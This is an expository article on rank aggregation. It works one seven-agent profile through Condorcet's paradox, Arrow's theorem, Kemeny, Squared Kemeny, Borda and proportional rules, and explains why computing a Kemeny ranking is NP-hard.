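# Combining many rankings into one: preference aggregation and the difficulty of computing a consensus

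## The task and its basic terms

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same things into one ranking that fits them all as well as possible. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Computer scientists also work on it, because programs now produce many of the rankings that need to be combined. The task is difficult for two reasons. First, majorities can contradict each other, so voting on every pair of alternatives sometimes produces no ranking. This has been known since 1785. Second, the best-known rule for resolving these contradictions, which John Kemeny published in 1959, is hard to compute, as computer scientists proved in 1989.

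### Who needs a joint ranking

A panel of judges is the familiar case of rank aggregation. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) point out in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* that a single judge leaves little to solve, because that judge's ranking, biases included, is the output. With several judges, someone has to decide how to handle each disagreement. In *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, Peters (2026) lists applications that include merging university rankings and running meta-search engines, which send one query to several search engines and combine the result lists.

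Software agents that must act together have the same problem. Suppose seven delivery robots share a depot and can follow only one joint plan. Each robot ranks the candidate plans by its own criteria. The robots need a full ranking, not just a winner, so that if the top plan turns out to be infeasible, they can move to the second without starting over. Some systems have no central computer to collect the rankings. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) deals with that case by having the agents reach a consensus ranking through gossip, in which each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours.

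Language models now also supply rankings. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), they act as the judges, and a rank aggregation method combines their judgments. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) describes a system that combines rankings from several AI agents by plain and weighted averaging.

Dwork and colleagues note that an election usually has many voters and few candidates, whereas a meta-search engine has few voters (the search engines) and a huge number of candidates (the pages). To cover all cases with the same terms, we call the things to be ranked *alternatives* and write n for their number. An *agent* is a person, program, search engine or anything else that supplies one ranking, and k is the number of agents.

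### Profiles and pairwise counts

A *profile* is the collection of all k input rankings. Two agents may submit the same ranking, and both copies count. The profile below has seven agents and four alternatives, A, B, C and D. It is small enough to check by hand, and every method described later can run on it. "A B C D" means that A comes first and D last.

| Number of agents | Their ranking |
|---|---|
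| 3 | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A |
| 2 | C A B D |

The basic operation is to take two alternatives, ignore the rest, and count. Write w(a,b) for the number of agents that rank a above b. For A and B, the three agents with A B C D and the two with C A B D put A higher, so w(A,B) = 5. The two agents with B C D A disagree, so w(B,A) = 2. When w(a,b) is larger than w(b,a), a *beats* b by majority, and the difference w(a,b) − w(b,a) is the *majority margin*. Four alternatives make six pairs:

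| Result | From the 3 agents with A B C D | From the 2 with B C D A | From the 2 with C A B D | Count | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 to 2 | 3 |
| B beats C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 to 2 | 3 |
| C beats A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 to 3 | 1 |
| A beats D | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 to 2 | 3 |
| B beats D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 to 0 | 7 |
| C beats D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 to 0 | 7 |

The *majority graph* is a drawing of this table. It has a point for each alternative and an arrow from a to b whenever a beats b, with the margin as the arrow's weight. This one has six arrows, one for every pair. The two counts for a pair always add up to k, so no pair can tie when the number of agents is odd. With an even number of agents ties can occur, and a tied pair gets no arrow. A majority graph with an arrow between every two alternatives is called a *tournament*, after a round-robin in which everybody plays everybody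 once and no game ends in a draw.

The majority graph contains less information than the profile, since different profiles can have the same graph. For example, adding two agents with exactly opposite rankings, such as D A C B and B C A D, leaves every margin unchanged because the two agents cancel out on each pair.

### Condorcet's paradox

In the majority graph, D ranks last because A, B and C all beat it. But the arrows among those three form a loop, since A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such a loop is called a *majority cycle*, and no ranking of A, B and C agrees with all three majorities.

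An alternative that beats every other alternative by majority is a *Condorcet winner*. When one exists, it is the obvious choice for first place. The seven-ranking profile has none because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered the phenomenon in 1785. In the textbook version, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), three people have the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B. Deleting D from the profile above leaves these same three rankings, with three agents holding the first and two holding each of the others.

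This is a paradox because every agent is consistent and the inconsistency appears only in the totals. Each agent here agrees with exactly two of the three majorities in the loop. An agent with A B C D, for instance, agrees that A is above B and B above C, but not that C is above A. The three winning counts therefore add up to twice the number of agents, 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. No agent can ever agree with all three steps of such a loop, since its own ranking would then be circular. With k agents, the three counts therefore sum to at most 2k, so the majorities cannot all be larger than two thirds. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) uses the general form of this classical fact, which is that if more than two thirds of the rankings support the majority on every pair, the majorities contain no cycle of any length and put the alternatives in a single order.

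In the example, the two 5-to-2 majorities meet that threshold and the 4-to-3 majority does not. If one of the two agents with the ranking C A B D switched to A C B D, A would beat C by 4 to 3. The cycle would then disappear, and the majorities would give the order A B C D.

A cycle causes a practical problem when a group decides by successive votes, because whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the outcome without anyone changing a preference. If the seven agents vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with A against C, C wins and then loses to B.

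### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority voting fails here, but perhaps some cleverer method would not. The economist Kenneth Arrow did not test methods one at a time. In work that he began as a graduate student and published in 1951, he wrote down what one might want from any method and asked which methods qualify. His conditions, in the form that is now standard, are these:

- The method accepts every possible profile, whatever the agents report.
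- The output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every agent puts a above b, the output does too.
- There is no dictator, that is, no agent whose every strict preference reappears in the output on every profile.
- The output's order of a and b depends only on how the agents order a and b. Where they place a third alternative makes no difference. (The usual name for this is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.)

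Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives no method satisfies all five.

The seven-ranking profile illustrates why Arrow's theorem holds, at least for methods that follow the majorities whenever the majorities form a ranking. Moving C to last place in all seven rankings leaves every agent's order of A and B unchanged, and the majorities then form the ranking A B D C, so such a method puts A above B. By independence, it must also put A above B on the original profile. By the same reasoning, moving A to last place gives B above C, and moving B to last place gives C above A. The method therefore has to output a cycle, which the second condition forbids. Arrow's theorem is much stronger than this argument, since it also covers methods that ignore majorities entirely.

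The result rules out any method with all five properties, but many methods have four. Pairwise majority voting lacks only the second, and copying the ranking of one fixed agent lacks only the fourth. Most practical methods, including Kemeny's rule, give up independence, so the output can reverse A and C because some agents have moved B, even though no agent has changed their mind about A and C. For a team of robots or a search engine, this is a real drawback, but a less serious one than having no ranking or obeying a single agent.

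According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, hold that Arrow's theorem shows government by the will of the people to be an incoherent illusion, while others reply that it is unreasonable to demand all five conditions at once. The first condition is a natural one to relax, and Arrow himself recognized that it can be too demanding. If people are dividing a pie and each is known to care only about the size of their own slice, a method does not need to handle a preference for a smaller slice. Another way to avoid the result is to have agents report grades on a common scale, because the theorem applies to rankings.

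### The distance between two rankings

Judging how well an output fits the inputs requires a measure of misfit. The most common is the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite orders. The rankings A B C and B A C are at distance 1 because they differ only in the order of A and B.

In the seven-ranking profile, A B C D and C A B D are at distance 2 because they differ on the order of A and C and of B and C. A B C D and B C D A are at distance 3 because they differ on the order of A and each of B, C and D. B C D A and C A B D are also at distance 3 because they differ on the order of A and B, of A and D, and of B and C.

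The same distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other, so Dwork and colleagues also call it the "bubble sort" distance, after the sorting method that works by such swaps. Turning B C D A into A B C D takes three swaps, because A has to move up past D, C and B. The largest possible distance, between two exactly opposite rankings, is the total number of pairs, n(n−1)/2, which is 6 for four alternatives. The Kendall tau coefficient, a related quantity with a similar name, is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, and for A B C and B A C it is (2 − 1)/3, or one third.

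All this assumes rankings without ties. Allowing ties increases the number of possible rankings (from 6 to 13 for three alternatives), and the plain Kendall tau distance does not apply to rankings with ties. In 1962, Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell proposed a distance that handles ties, and *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* uses the corresponding space of rankings.

### From Borda to computer science

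The two oldest approaches are to award points and to compare pairs. Ramon Llull described a system of pairwise contests in 1299, and Nicholas of Cusa described a points system in 1435. The modern debate began in France in 1781, when the mathematician and naval engineer Jean-Charles de Borda published a system in which each agent gives an alternative one point for every alternative the agent ranks below it. Condorcet published his book on pairwise majorities and the paradox in 1785. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, studied the question in the 19th century, and the economist Duncan Black did so in the 1940s, shortly before Arrow. In 1959 Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the profile.

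Thirty years later John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that computing such a ranking is NP-hard, and the subject has also been part of computer science since then. In July 2026 Peters and Madarasi independently settled how hard the problem is for three input rankings, a question that had been open for 25 years.

Computer scientists count a problem as efficiently solvable if some algorithm answers every input in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of whether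 Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. A *reduction* from one problem to another is a fast translation that turns every input of the first into an input of the second with the same answer, so any fast algorithm for the second can also be used to solve the first. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

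To show by reduction that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into the new one. It is easy to get this direction backwards.

Whether P equals NP is still open. Fortnow believes that they differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A faster algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026, but it did not settle the question because it applies to a family of logic problems and not to NP in general, as he explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so some inputs to an NP-hard problem may be easy. Even if P differs from NP, existing solvers could work perfectly well on the inputs that people care about.

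## Deciding what the best compromise is

The Kendall tau distance measures how far an output is from one agent's ranking. With seven agents there are seven distances, which have to be combined into one score. Kemeny's rule adds them up. One could also add their squares, use only the largest, or choose a distance that counts something other than pairs, and these choices give different answers on the seven-ranking profile.

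### Five rules on one profile

Write r for a possible output, r₁ to r_k for the agents' rankings, and d for the Kendall tau distance.

- *Kemeny's rule* picks the r with the smallest sum d(r, r₁) + … + d(r, r_k), its *Kemeny score*.
- *Squared Kemeny* picks the r with the smallest sum of squares d(r, r₁)² + … + d(r, r_k)².
- The *minimax rule* picks the r whose largest distance to any agent is smallest. That largest distance is the *radius*.
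- The *Spearman footrule* replaces d. For each agent it adds up, over all alternatives, how many places the alternative's position in r differs from its position in the agent's ranking. The rule picks the r with the smallest total.
- The *Borda count* needs no distance. It sorts the alternatives by the points of Borda's 1781 system, and the total for a is the sum of w(a,b) over every other b.

| Rule | Output | Value there | Value at the rival output |
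|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | A B C D | 10 | 12 at B C A D |
| Squared Kemeny | B C A D | 22 | 26 at A B C D |
| Minimax | B C A D | 2 | 3 at A B C D |
| Footrule | A B C D | 20 | 24 at B C A D |
| Borda | B, then A and C tied, then D | 14, 13, 13, 2 points | |

The first three rows come from the same six distances. A B C D is at distance 0 from the three agents who submitted it, 3 from the two who submitted B C D A, and 2 from the two who submitted C A B D. For B C A D, the distances are 2, 1 and 2. So A B C D matches three agents' rankings exactly but suits two agents rather badly, while B C A D is nobody's own ranking but is never far from anyone's. Adding the distances favours A B C D. Adding their squares favours B C A D, because squaring gives more weight to the distance of 3.

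One can show that 10 is the lowest Kemeny score without checking all 24 rankings. Peters writes the score as a fixed part plus a part that depends on the output. The fixed part is the sum of the minority sizes over all pairs, here 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 9. Each time the output goes against a majority, the score rises by that majority's margin. Because of the cycle, every output goes against at least one majority, and the smallest possible increase is the margin of 1 for C over A.

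The minimax rule is appealing when one badly served agent can leave or block the plan. Its weakness is that it ignores how many agents submit each ranking. If three thousand agents instead of three submitted A B C D, the output would still be B C A D.

Borda's weakness is that removing D changes the winner from B to A, even though D loses to all three others. Without D, A has 8 points, B has 7 and C has 6. The two agents who ranked them B C D A had put D between C and A, which gave B and C an extra point over A each time. Kemeny's rule gives A B C with or without D. Other points rules share Borda's weakness to some degree, including reciprocal rank fusion, which search engines use to merge result lists. But Borda is the easiest of the five rules to compute, since it needs only one pass over the rankings and a sort.

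The footrule is also easy to compute, since each alternative's contribution to the total distance depends only on its place, so the problem reduces to matching alternatives to places. But it can choose the wrong winner. For example, three agents might have the rankings B A C D, C A D B and D A B C. A beats each of the others by 2 to 1, but the footrule's best outputs put A second, where every agent has it, for a total distance of 12. Putting A first gives at least 14. Two of the three agents prefer A to whichever alternative goes first instead, though some readers will find second place reasonable.

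### The axioms behind Kemeny's rule

Comparing rules by their outputs on examples settles little, because every rule does well on some examples. The alternative is to state general properties and check which rules satisfy them. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) does this with three properties, in a setting where a rule can return several tied rankings.

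- *Neutrality*: renaming the alternatives renames the output in the same way and changes nothing else.
- *Reinforcement* (they call it consistency): if two separate groups apply the rule and some rankings appear in both outputs, then the merged group's output consists of exactly those shared rankings.
- *The Condorcet property*: if a beats b by majority, no output places b immediately above a. If a and b tie, then swapping them where they are neighbours in an output gives another output.

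They proved that Kemeny's rule is the only rule with all three properties. It is not obvious why these properties require minimising a sum of distances, but the seven-ranking profile is small enough to work through the argument on it.

First, the rule can depend only on the majority margins. If every pair in a group ties, the second half of the Condorcet property lets neighbours always trade places, so all 24 rankings are outputs. By reinforcement, merging such a group with another leaves the other's output unchanged. Now suppose two profiles P and Q have the same margins, and let Q′ be Q with every ranking reversed. Every pair ties when P and Q′ are merged, so adding Q gives the output of Q. Every pair also ties when Q and Q′ are merged, so adding P gives the output of P. Both merges contain the same three profiles, so P and Q have the same output.

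Next, split the margins of the profile into two parts.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | A over D | B over D | C over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-ranking profile | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Part one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Part two | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Three agents with the rankings D A B C, B C A D and C A B D produce part one. The original seven agents, plus three with the reverse of those rankings, produce part two. The two groups together have the same margins as the original profile, because the three added rankings and their reversals cancel out.

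In part one, D loses to everyone, so it cannot be ranked immediately above any other option and must come last. The other three must follow the loop, so their order is A B C, B C A or C A B. Part one is unchanged if A is renamed B, B renamed C and C renamed A, so by neutrality, if any one of these orders is an output, all three are.

In part two, D again comes last, but A and C tie. If B C A were an output, B A C would have to be one too, and there B stands immediately above A although A beats B. C A B fails similarly, because A C B would also have to be an output, and there C stands immediately above B although B beats C. Every other order except A B C breaks the Condorcet property directly, so the only output for part two is A B C D. This is also an output for part one, so by reinforcement it is the output for the whole profile. The axioms therefore require overriding the weakest majority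 in the cycle, as minimising the Kemeny score does.

The Condorcet property implies the *extended Condorcet criterion*. If the alternatives can be split into two blocks so that every member of the first beats every member of the second by majority, the output must rank the whole first block above the whole second. Otherwise, some member of the second block would appear immediately above a member of the first, which the property rules out. When the first block has only one member, that member is a Condorcet winner. In the seven-ranking profile, D is the only member of the second block.

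Borda fails only the Condorcet property. If we drop D and the two C A B D agents from the profile, three agents with A B C and two with B C A remain. A beats both others by 3 to 2, but Borda gives B 7 points and A 6. Squared Kemeny also puts B first, and Young and Levenglick rejected it for that reason. The minimax rule chooses a middle position here too, B A C, but its more basic failure is reinforcement, as *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) points out for rules of this kind in general. For example, if two agents have A B C and C B A, the other four rankings are equally good, with radius 2. If two other agents have A B C and B C A, the only best answer is B A C. Reinforcement therefore requires B A C alone for all four agents together, but the minimax rule returns a tie between B A C, B C A and C A B.

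Reinforcement is appealing because it requires two committees that agree to still agree when they merge, but Kemeny's rule satisfies it only for whole rankings. If two committees agree on the winner but disagree further down, the merged committee may pick a different winner. Young and Levenglick proved that no method that picks only a winner can both satisfy reinforcement for winners and always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Reinforcement is therefore a weaker argument for Kemeny's rule when a group needs only a winner than when it needs the full ranking.

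Kemeny's rule also satisfies part of Arrow's independence condition. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) restates a later theorem by Peyton Young that Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats agents alike, treats alternatives alike, respects unanimity, satisfies reinforcement, and is independent at the top and at the bottom. Independence at the top means that deleting the first-placed alternative and rerunning the rule leaves the others in the same order, and independence at the bottom means the same for the last-placed alternative. Applying both repeatedly shows that the rule would rank the alternatives in any unbroken stretch of the output the same way if they were the only ones. This is because reordering a stretch changes only the part of the score that comes from pairs within it, so a better order for the stretch would also improve the whole ranking.

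Kemeny's rule does not satisfy full independence of irrelevant alternatives. With B present, the output places A above C. If B is deleted from the seven rankings, C beats A by 4 to 3 and no other majority conflicts with that result, so the output becomes C A D. The local condition allows this reversal because B was ranked between A and C. Some papers nevertheless say that the rule satisfies full independence, possibly because Kemeny derived his distance from axioms, one of which Young and Levenglick describe as "a kind of independence of irrelevant alternatives condition". That axiom constrains the distance between two rankings and does not carry over to the rule built on that distance.

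### Kemeny's rule as an estimate

The second argument for Kemeny's rule starts from a different idea of what the agents are doing. Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* describes two views of voting. In the first, people want different things and need a fair compromise. In the second, which the eighteenth-century founders held, people want the same thing but make mistakes about it, so the task is to find the ranking most likely to be correct. Condorcet took this second view and supplied a noise model.

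Suppose that a true ranking exists. Each agent judges each pair separately and gets it right with the same probability p, which is more than one half. There are N = n(n−1)/2 pairs, so k agents make kN judgments. If r is the true ranking and K(r) is its Kemeny score, then exactly K(r) of those judgments are mistakes, and the probability of seeing this set of judgments is

p^(kN − K(r)) · (1 − p)^K(r) = p^(kN) · φ^K(r), where φ = (1 − p)/p.

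Only the last factor depends on r. Since p is above one half, φ is below 1, so the probability is highest where K(r) is lowest. The Kemeny ranking is therefore the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the ranking that, if true, would make the data most probable.

In this model, an agent who judges pairs separately may produce a loop instead of a ranking. The *Mallows model*, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, avoids this by assigning probability only to rankings. If the true ranking is r, an agent reports v with probability φ^d(v, r)/Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)⋯(1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)) for every r. Multiplying over the agents gives φ^K(r) divided by a constant, so the maximum-likelihood ranking is again Kemeny's.

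For the seven-ranking profile with p = 0.6, φ is 2/3. A B C D has score 10, while B C A D and C A B D each have score 12, so the data are 1/φ² = 2.25 times as likely under A B C D as under either of the others. A B C D is therefore the best guess, but the other two remain quite plausible.

Young (1988) noted in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the most likely ranking need not start with the alternative most likely to be best. An alternative's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. When p is barely above one half, φ^K(r) is close to 1 − (1 − φ)K(r), so the alternative a most likely to be best is the one with the smallest total K(r) over the rankings that put a first. Pairs without a add the same amount to this total for every a, so the totals differ only because of the number of times an agent ranked something above a. That number is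 smallest for the alternative with the most Borda points, so Borda finds the alternative most likely to be best when agents are very noisy. For the seven rankings, if all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand, B is most likely to be best as long as agents get fewer than about 53 pairs in a hundred right, and A is most likely to be best above that rate.

All of this depends on there being a true ranking. Lu and Boutilier (2010), in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, accept the argument for cases like ranking sports teams by quality, or combining several classifiers' rankings of the possible labels for one object. They find it hard to reconcile with people who want different things. Seven delivery robots with different routes and loads also have different preferences, so a robot that ranks plan A last is not making a mistake. Even where a true ranking exists, the derivation multiplies probabilities,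 so it needs the agents' errors to be independent. It gives too much weight to agents that learned from the same source and share its errors. It also assumes that two nearly equal options are as easy to compare as two at opposite ends of the list, which is rarely true.

### What the ranking is for

Lu and Boutilier make a more basic objection, that people usually compute a consensus ranking without saying what they will do with it. If only the winner matters, there is little reason to minimise disagreements about seventh and eighth place. They propose one concrete use, in which a hiring committee ranks the candidates before it knows who will accept, then goes down the list to the first one available. A committee member is dissatisfied if the chosen candidate is not their favourite among those available, and the best ranking minimises the expected number of dissatisfied members.

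Suppose each alternative is unavailable with probability u, independently of the others. If u = 1/2, every set of available alternatives is equally likely, and for the seven rankings, the output A B C D leaves 26/16, or about 1.6, agents dissatisfied on average, against 2 for B C A D. If u is close to 0, nearly every alternative stays available and only the agents' first choices count, so the alternative with the most first places goes at the top of the output. If u is close to 1, more than two alternatives are almost never available together. The cases that matter then have exactly two available, and the expected dissatisfaction becomes proportional to the Kemeny score. Lu and Boutilier show that Kemeny's ranking is optimal under certain conditions of this kind, but that in general it can produce twice as many expected disagreements as the best ranking.

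This applies closely to the robots, which needed a full ranking so that they would have a fallback. If plans rarely fail, many of the comparisons that Kemeny's rule takes into account will never matter. Any ranking also has a limitation as a fallback list. When only A and C are feasible, the ranking A B C D selects A, though four of the seven agents prefer C. A rule that held a new vote for every feasible set would select C, but it could not be written down as a short list.

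*Setwise* versions of Kemeny's rule lie between these two. The 3-wise version adds to the Kemeny score, for every set of three alternatives, the number of agents whose favourite in the set differs from the output's favourite. This gives more weight to the top of the list. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) reports that the 3-wise rule lacks the Condorcet property. Suppose three agents rank B A C, three rank C A B, and one ranks A B C. A is widely acceptable and beats both others by 4 to 3, but it is only one agent's favourite. The 3-wise score, which the rule minimizes, is 14 for B A C and 15 for A B C. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) shows that versions of the Condorcet and extended Condorcet criteria still hold when the majorities are large enough, and describes the 3-wise rule as more suitable than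 Kemeny's in many respects.

### Giving minorities a share

A more serious objection to Kemeny's rule is that it can be unfair. If more than half of the agents submit the same ranking, the rule returns that ranking, whatever the others submit. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) gives the example of a hotel website where the user wants 60 percent weight on price, 30 on reviews and 10 on location. Kemeny's rule returns the list sorted by price, so reviews and location have no influence even though the user gave them 40 percent of the weight.

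Along with the rule now named after him, Kemeny proposed a version that squares the distances, which Lederer and colleagues revive as Squared Kemeny. Kemeny's rule acts like a median, and Squared Kemeny acts like a mean. In their example, rankings lie on a line numbered 0 to 10, where each step swaps one pair that has not been swapped before. Position 0 has 30 percent of the weight, position 2 has 30 percent, position 4 has 10 percent and position 10 has 30 percent. Kemeny's rule picks position 2, the median. Squared Kemeny picks the average, 0.3 × (0 + 2 + 10) + 0.1 × 4 = 4. With only two input rankings, Squared Kemeny splits their disagreements in proportion to their weights. If the two rankings differ on 10 pairs and carry 70 and 30 percent of the weight, the output agrees with the first on 7 of those pairs and with the second on 3.

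Lederer and colleagues turn that last behaviour into an axiom. They prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies it together with neutrality, reinforcement and continuity (a group that is large enough relative to another can always outvote it). Young and Levenglick's theorem also assumes neutrality and reinforcement, so the choice between median and mean depends on whether the majority should always decide the order of two neighbours in the consensus ranking, or whether a group with 30 percent of the weight should win about 30 percent of its disputes.

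For more than two input rankings the protection is weaker. An input with share α of the weight is never further from the output than √((1 − α)/α) times the number of pairs. For α = 0.8 that is half of all pairs, and for α of one half or less the bound is empty. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, shows how badly things can go below that. His condition is that an input ranking with share α should agree with the output on at least α times the number of pairs, rounded down. Take five alternatives with these weights:

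| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 30% | 1 5 4 3 2 |
| 30% | 2 5 4 3 1 |
| 30% | 3 4 5 2 1 |

The consensus should agree with the first ranking on one of the ten pairs, but Squared Kemeny returns 5 4 3 2 1, the exact reverse of that ranking, so the two agree on none.

Lederer's remedy is the *Proportional Sequential Borda rule*, which gives a group less influence over later places if it got its way early. Each ranking starts with a budget equal to its weight times the number of pairs of alternatives. In every round, the rule computes Borda scores with the remaining budgets as weights and gives the next place to the highest scorer. It then deducts from the budgets a total equal to the number of alternatives left below that place. It splits this deduction among the rankings in proportion to how much each contributed to the winning score, and no ranking loses more than it has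 left.

If each of the six pairs is worth 7 units, the budgets in the seven-ranking profile are whole numbers at first. Each agent starts with 6 units, and the three places cost 21, 14 and 7.

| Round | Placed | Left to the 3 agents with A B C D | Left to the 2 with B C D A | Left to the 2 with C A B D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | B | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | C | 5.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
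| 3 | A | | | |

The output is B C A D, the same as for Squared Kemeny. With B removed, C leads A in the second round by 33 points to 27, using the remaining budgets as weights. Equal weights would also have put C ahead, by 11 to 8, so the reduction in budgets does not change the order on this profile.

Lederer proves that the rule always meets his condition. The rule also guarantees every group with share α, whether or not its members have similar rankings, an average agreement of at least α/4 times the number of pairs, minus 3/16. The condition is easy to meet on the seven rankings. The groups are entitled to 2, 1 and 1 of the six pairs, and even Kemeny's A B C D gives them 6, 3 and 4.

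But counting pairs is a crude measure of influence. In one of Lederer's examples, six agents of equal weight all rank one of five alternatives last. An output that places it second still meets the condition, because each agent is entitled to one pair, and there is one pair on which all six agree with the output. He uses this case to motivate a stricter condition, which his rule also satisfies. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) deals with a related problem by counting only contested pairs, those on which not everybody agrees. It compares five rules on a population with a majority type and a minority type, each of which scores items by its own weights on two features. As the types' weights approach exact opposites, Borda, the ordinary average of the weights and the geometric median all move towards the majority's ranking, and the minority's share of the contested pairs falls towards zero.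 Proportional Sequential Borda and an average of the directions of the weights keep the minority's share up.

Proportional rules are not always better. If the agents are estimating a fact, giving the minority its share deliberately copies errors into the output, and Lederer and colleagues accept that Kemeny's rule suits that case. Proportionality over pairs also doesn't help a group that will use only the top-ranked alternative, because agents who wanted a different winner gain little from agreement about the order of the fourth and fifth.

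### When one ranking is too few

Every rule so far returns a single ranking, even when the agents fall into camps with little in common. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, propose returning several weighted rankings, which they call a *consensus ranking distribution*. The method divides the possible rankings into cells, finds the Kemeny ranking of the agents whose rankings fall in each cell, and weights it by the share of agents there. The misfit is the average distance between an agent's ranking and the Kemeny ranking of its cell.

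Their algorithm divides the agents by building a tree. It starts with all agents in one cell, and each step splits a cell by asking whether one alternative is ranked above another. On the seven-ranking profile, asking whether A is above B separates the three agents with A B C D and the two with C A B D from the two with B C D A. The first five have the Kemeny ranking A B C D, at a total distance of 4, and the other two agree completely. The output is therefore A B C D with weight 5/7 and B C D A with weight 2/7, and the total distance falls from 10 to 4. Asking about B and C, or about A and C, would have reduced it only to 6.

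One more split reduces the distance to 0 but returns the original profile, so it summarises nothing. The number of cells therefore has to be a compromise. Stopping early also helps when the agents are a sample from a larger population, because a cell with few members gives a poor estimate of the corresponding cell in the population. A group that must act on one plan cannot carry out a distribution, but it can learn from this one that its members disagree mainly about where to rank A, which the single ranking A B C D does not show.

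## Why a Kemeny ranking is hard to compute

Four alternatives have only 24 possible rankings, so anyone can find the Kemeny ranking of the seven-ranking profile by trying them all. Twenty alternatives have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. That number alone does not make the problem hard, because twenty numbers have just as many possible orders and a computer sorts them instantly. Sorting is fast because comparisons carry over. If a is larger than b and b is larger than c, then a must be larger than c, and there is no need to compare them. Majority preferences do not carry over in this way, as the cycle of A, B and C showed. A reduction from a known hard problem proves that no other shortcut exists unless P equals NP.

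### The score and the majority graph

Written as a formula, the split of the Kemeny score into a fixed part and a part that depends on the output is:

Kemeny score = sum over all pairs of min(w(a,b), w(b,a)) + sum of the margins that the output contradicts.

The ranking A B C D contradicts only the majority for C over A, which has a margin of 1, so its score is 9 + 1 = 10. The reverse ranking, D C B A, contradicts the other five majorities, whose margins add up to 23, so its score is 9 + 23 = 32.

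A Kemeny ranking is therefore one that minimizes the total margin of the majorities it contradicts. When the alternatives are listed in the ranking's order, these majorities are the arrows of the majority graph that point backwards. Removing them leaves a graph without cycles, because every remaining arrow points forwards. A set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles is called a *feedback arc set*.

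Conversely, any feedback arc set gives a ranking. Once the set is removed, some alternative has no arrow pointing to it, since otherwise following arrows backwards would eventually lead round a loop. We can rank that alternative first, delete it from the graph, and repeat. The resulting ranking contradicts no arrow outside the set. Kemeny's problem is therefore the same as finding a feedback arc set of minimum total weight in the majority graph.

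The seven-ranking profile has a single loop, and removing its lightest arrow, from C to A, breaks it. Larger graphs have many loops that share arrows, so removing the lightest arrow of each loop can remove more total margin than necessary. If ten loops share an arrow of margin 3, and each also has its own arrow of margin 1, removing the shared arrow breaks all ten loops and removes a margin of 3, while removing the ten light arrows removes a total of 10. Finding a smallest feedback arc set is NP-hard even when all arrows have the same weight. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo credit this classical result to Lawler and Karp in *The minimum feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments*.

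### From any graph to a profile

A hardness proof must turn an arbitrary graph into a profile. Translating profiles into majority graphs is not enough, because majority graphs might be an easy special case.

McGarvey's *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that every pattern of majorities can arise from some profile. The proof, as presented in Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein's *Tournament Solutions*, adds two agents for each arrow. For an arrow from a to b, one agent ranks a first, b second and the rest in any order. The other ranks the rest first, in the opposite order, and then a and b. Both put a above b, but they disagree on every other pair, so together they create a margin of 2 for a over b and leave every other pair tied.

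For the loop A → B → C → A, the construction gives these six agents:

| Arrow | One agent | The other agent |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | A B C | C A B |
| B → C | B C A | A B C |
| C → A | C A B | B C A |

The result is the textbook version of Condorcet's paradox with every ranking doubled, and each majority in the loop wins by 4 to 2.

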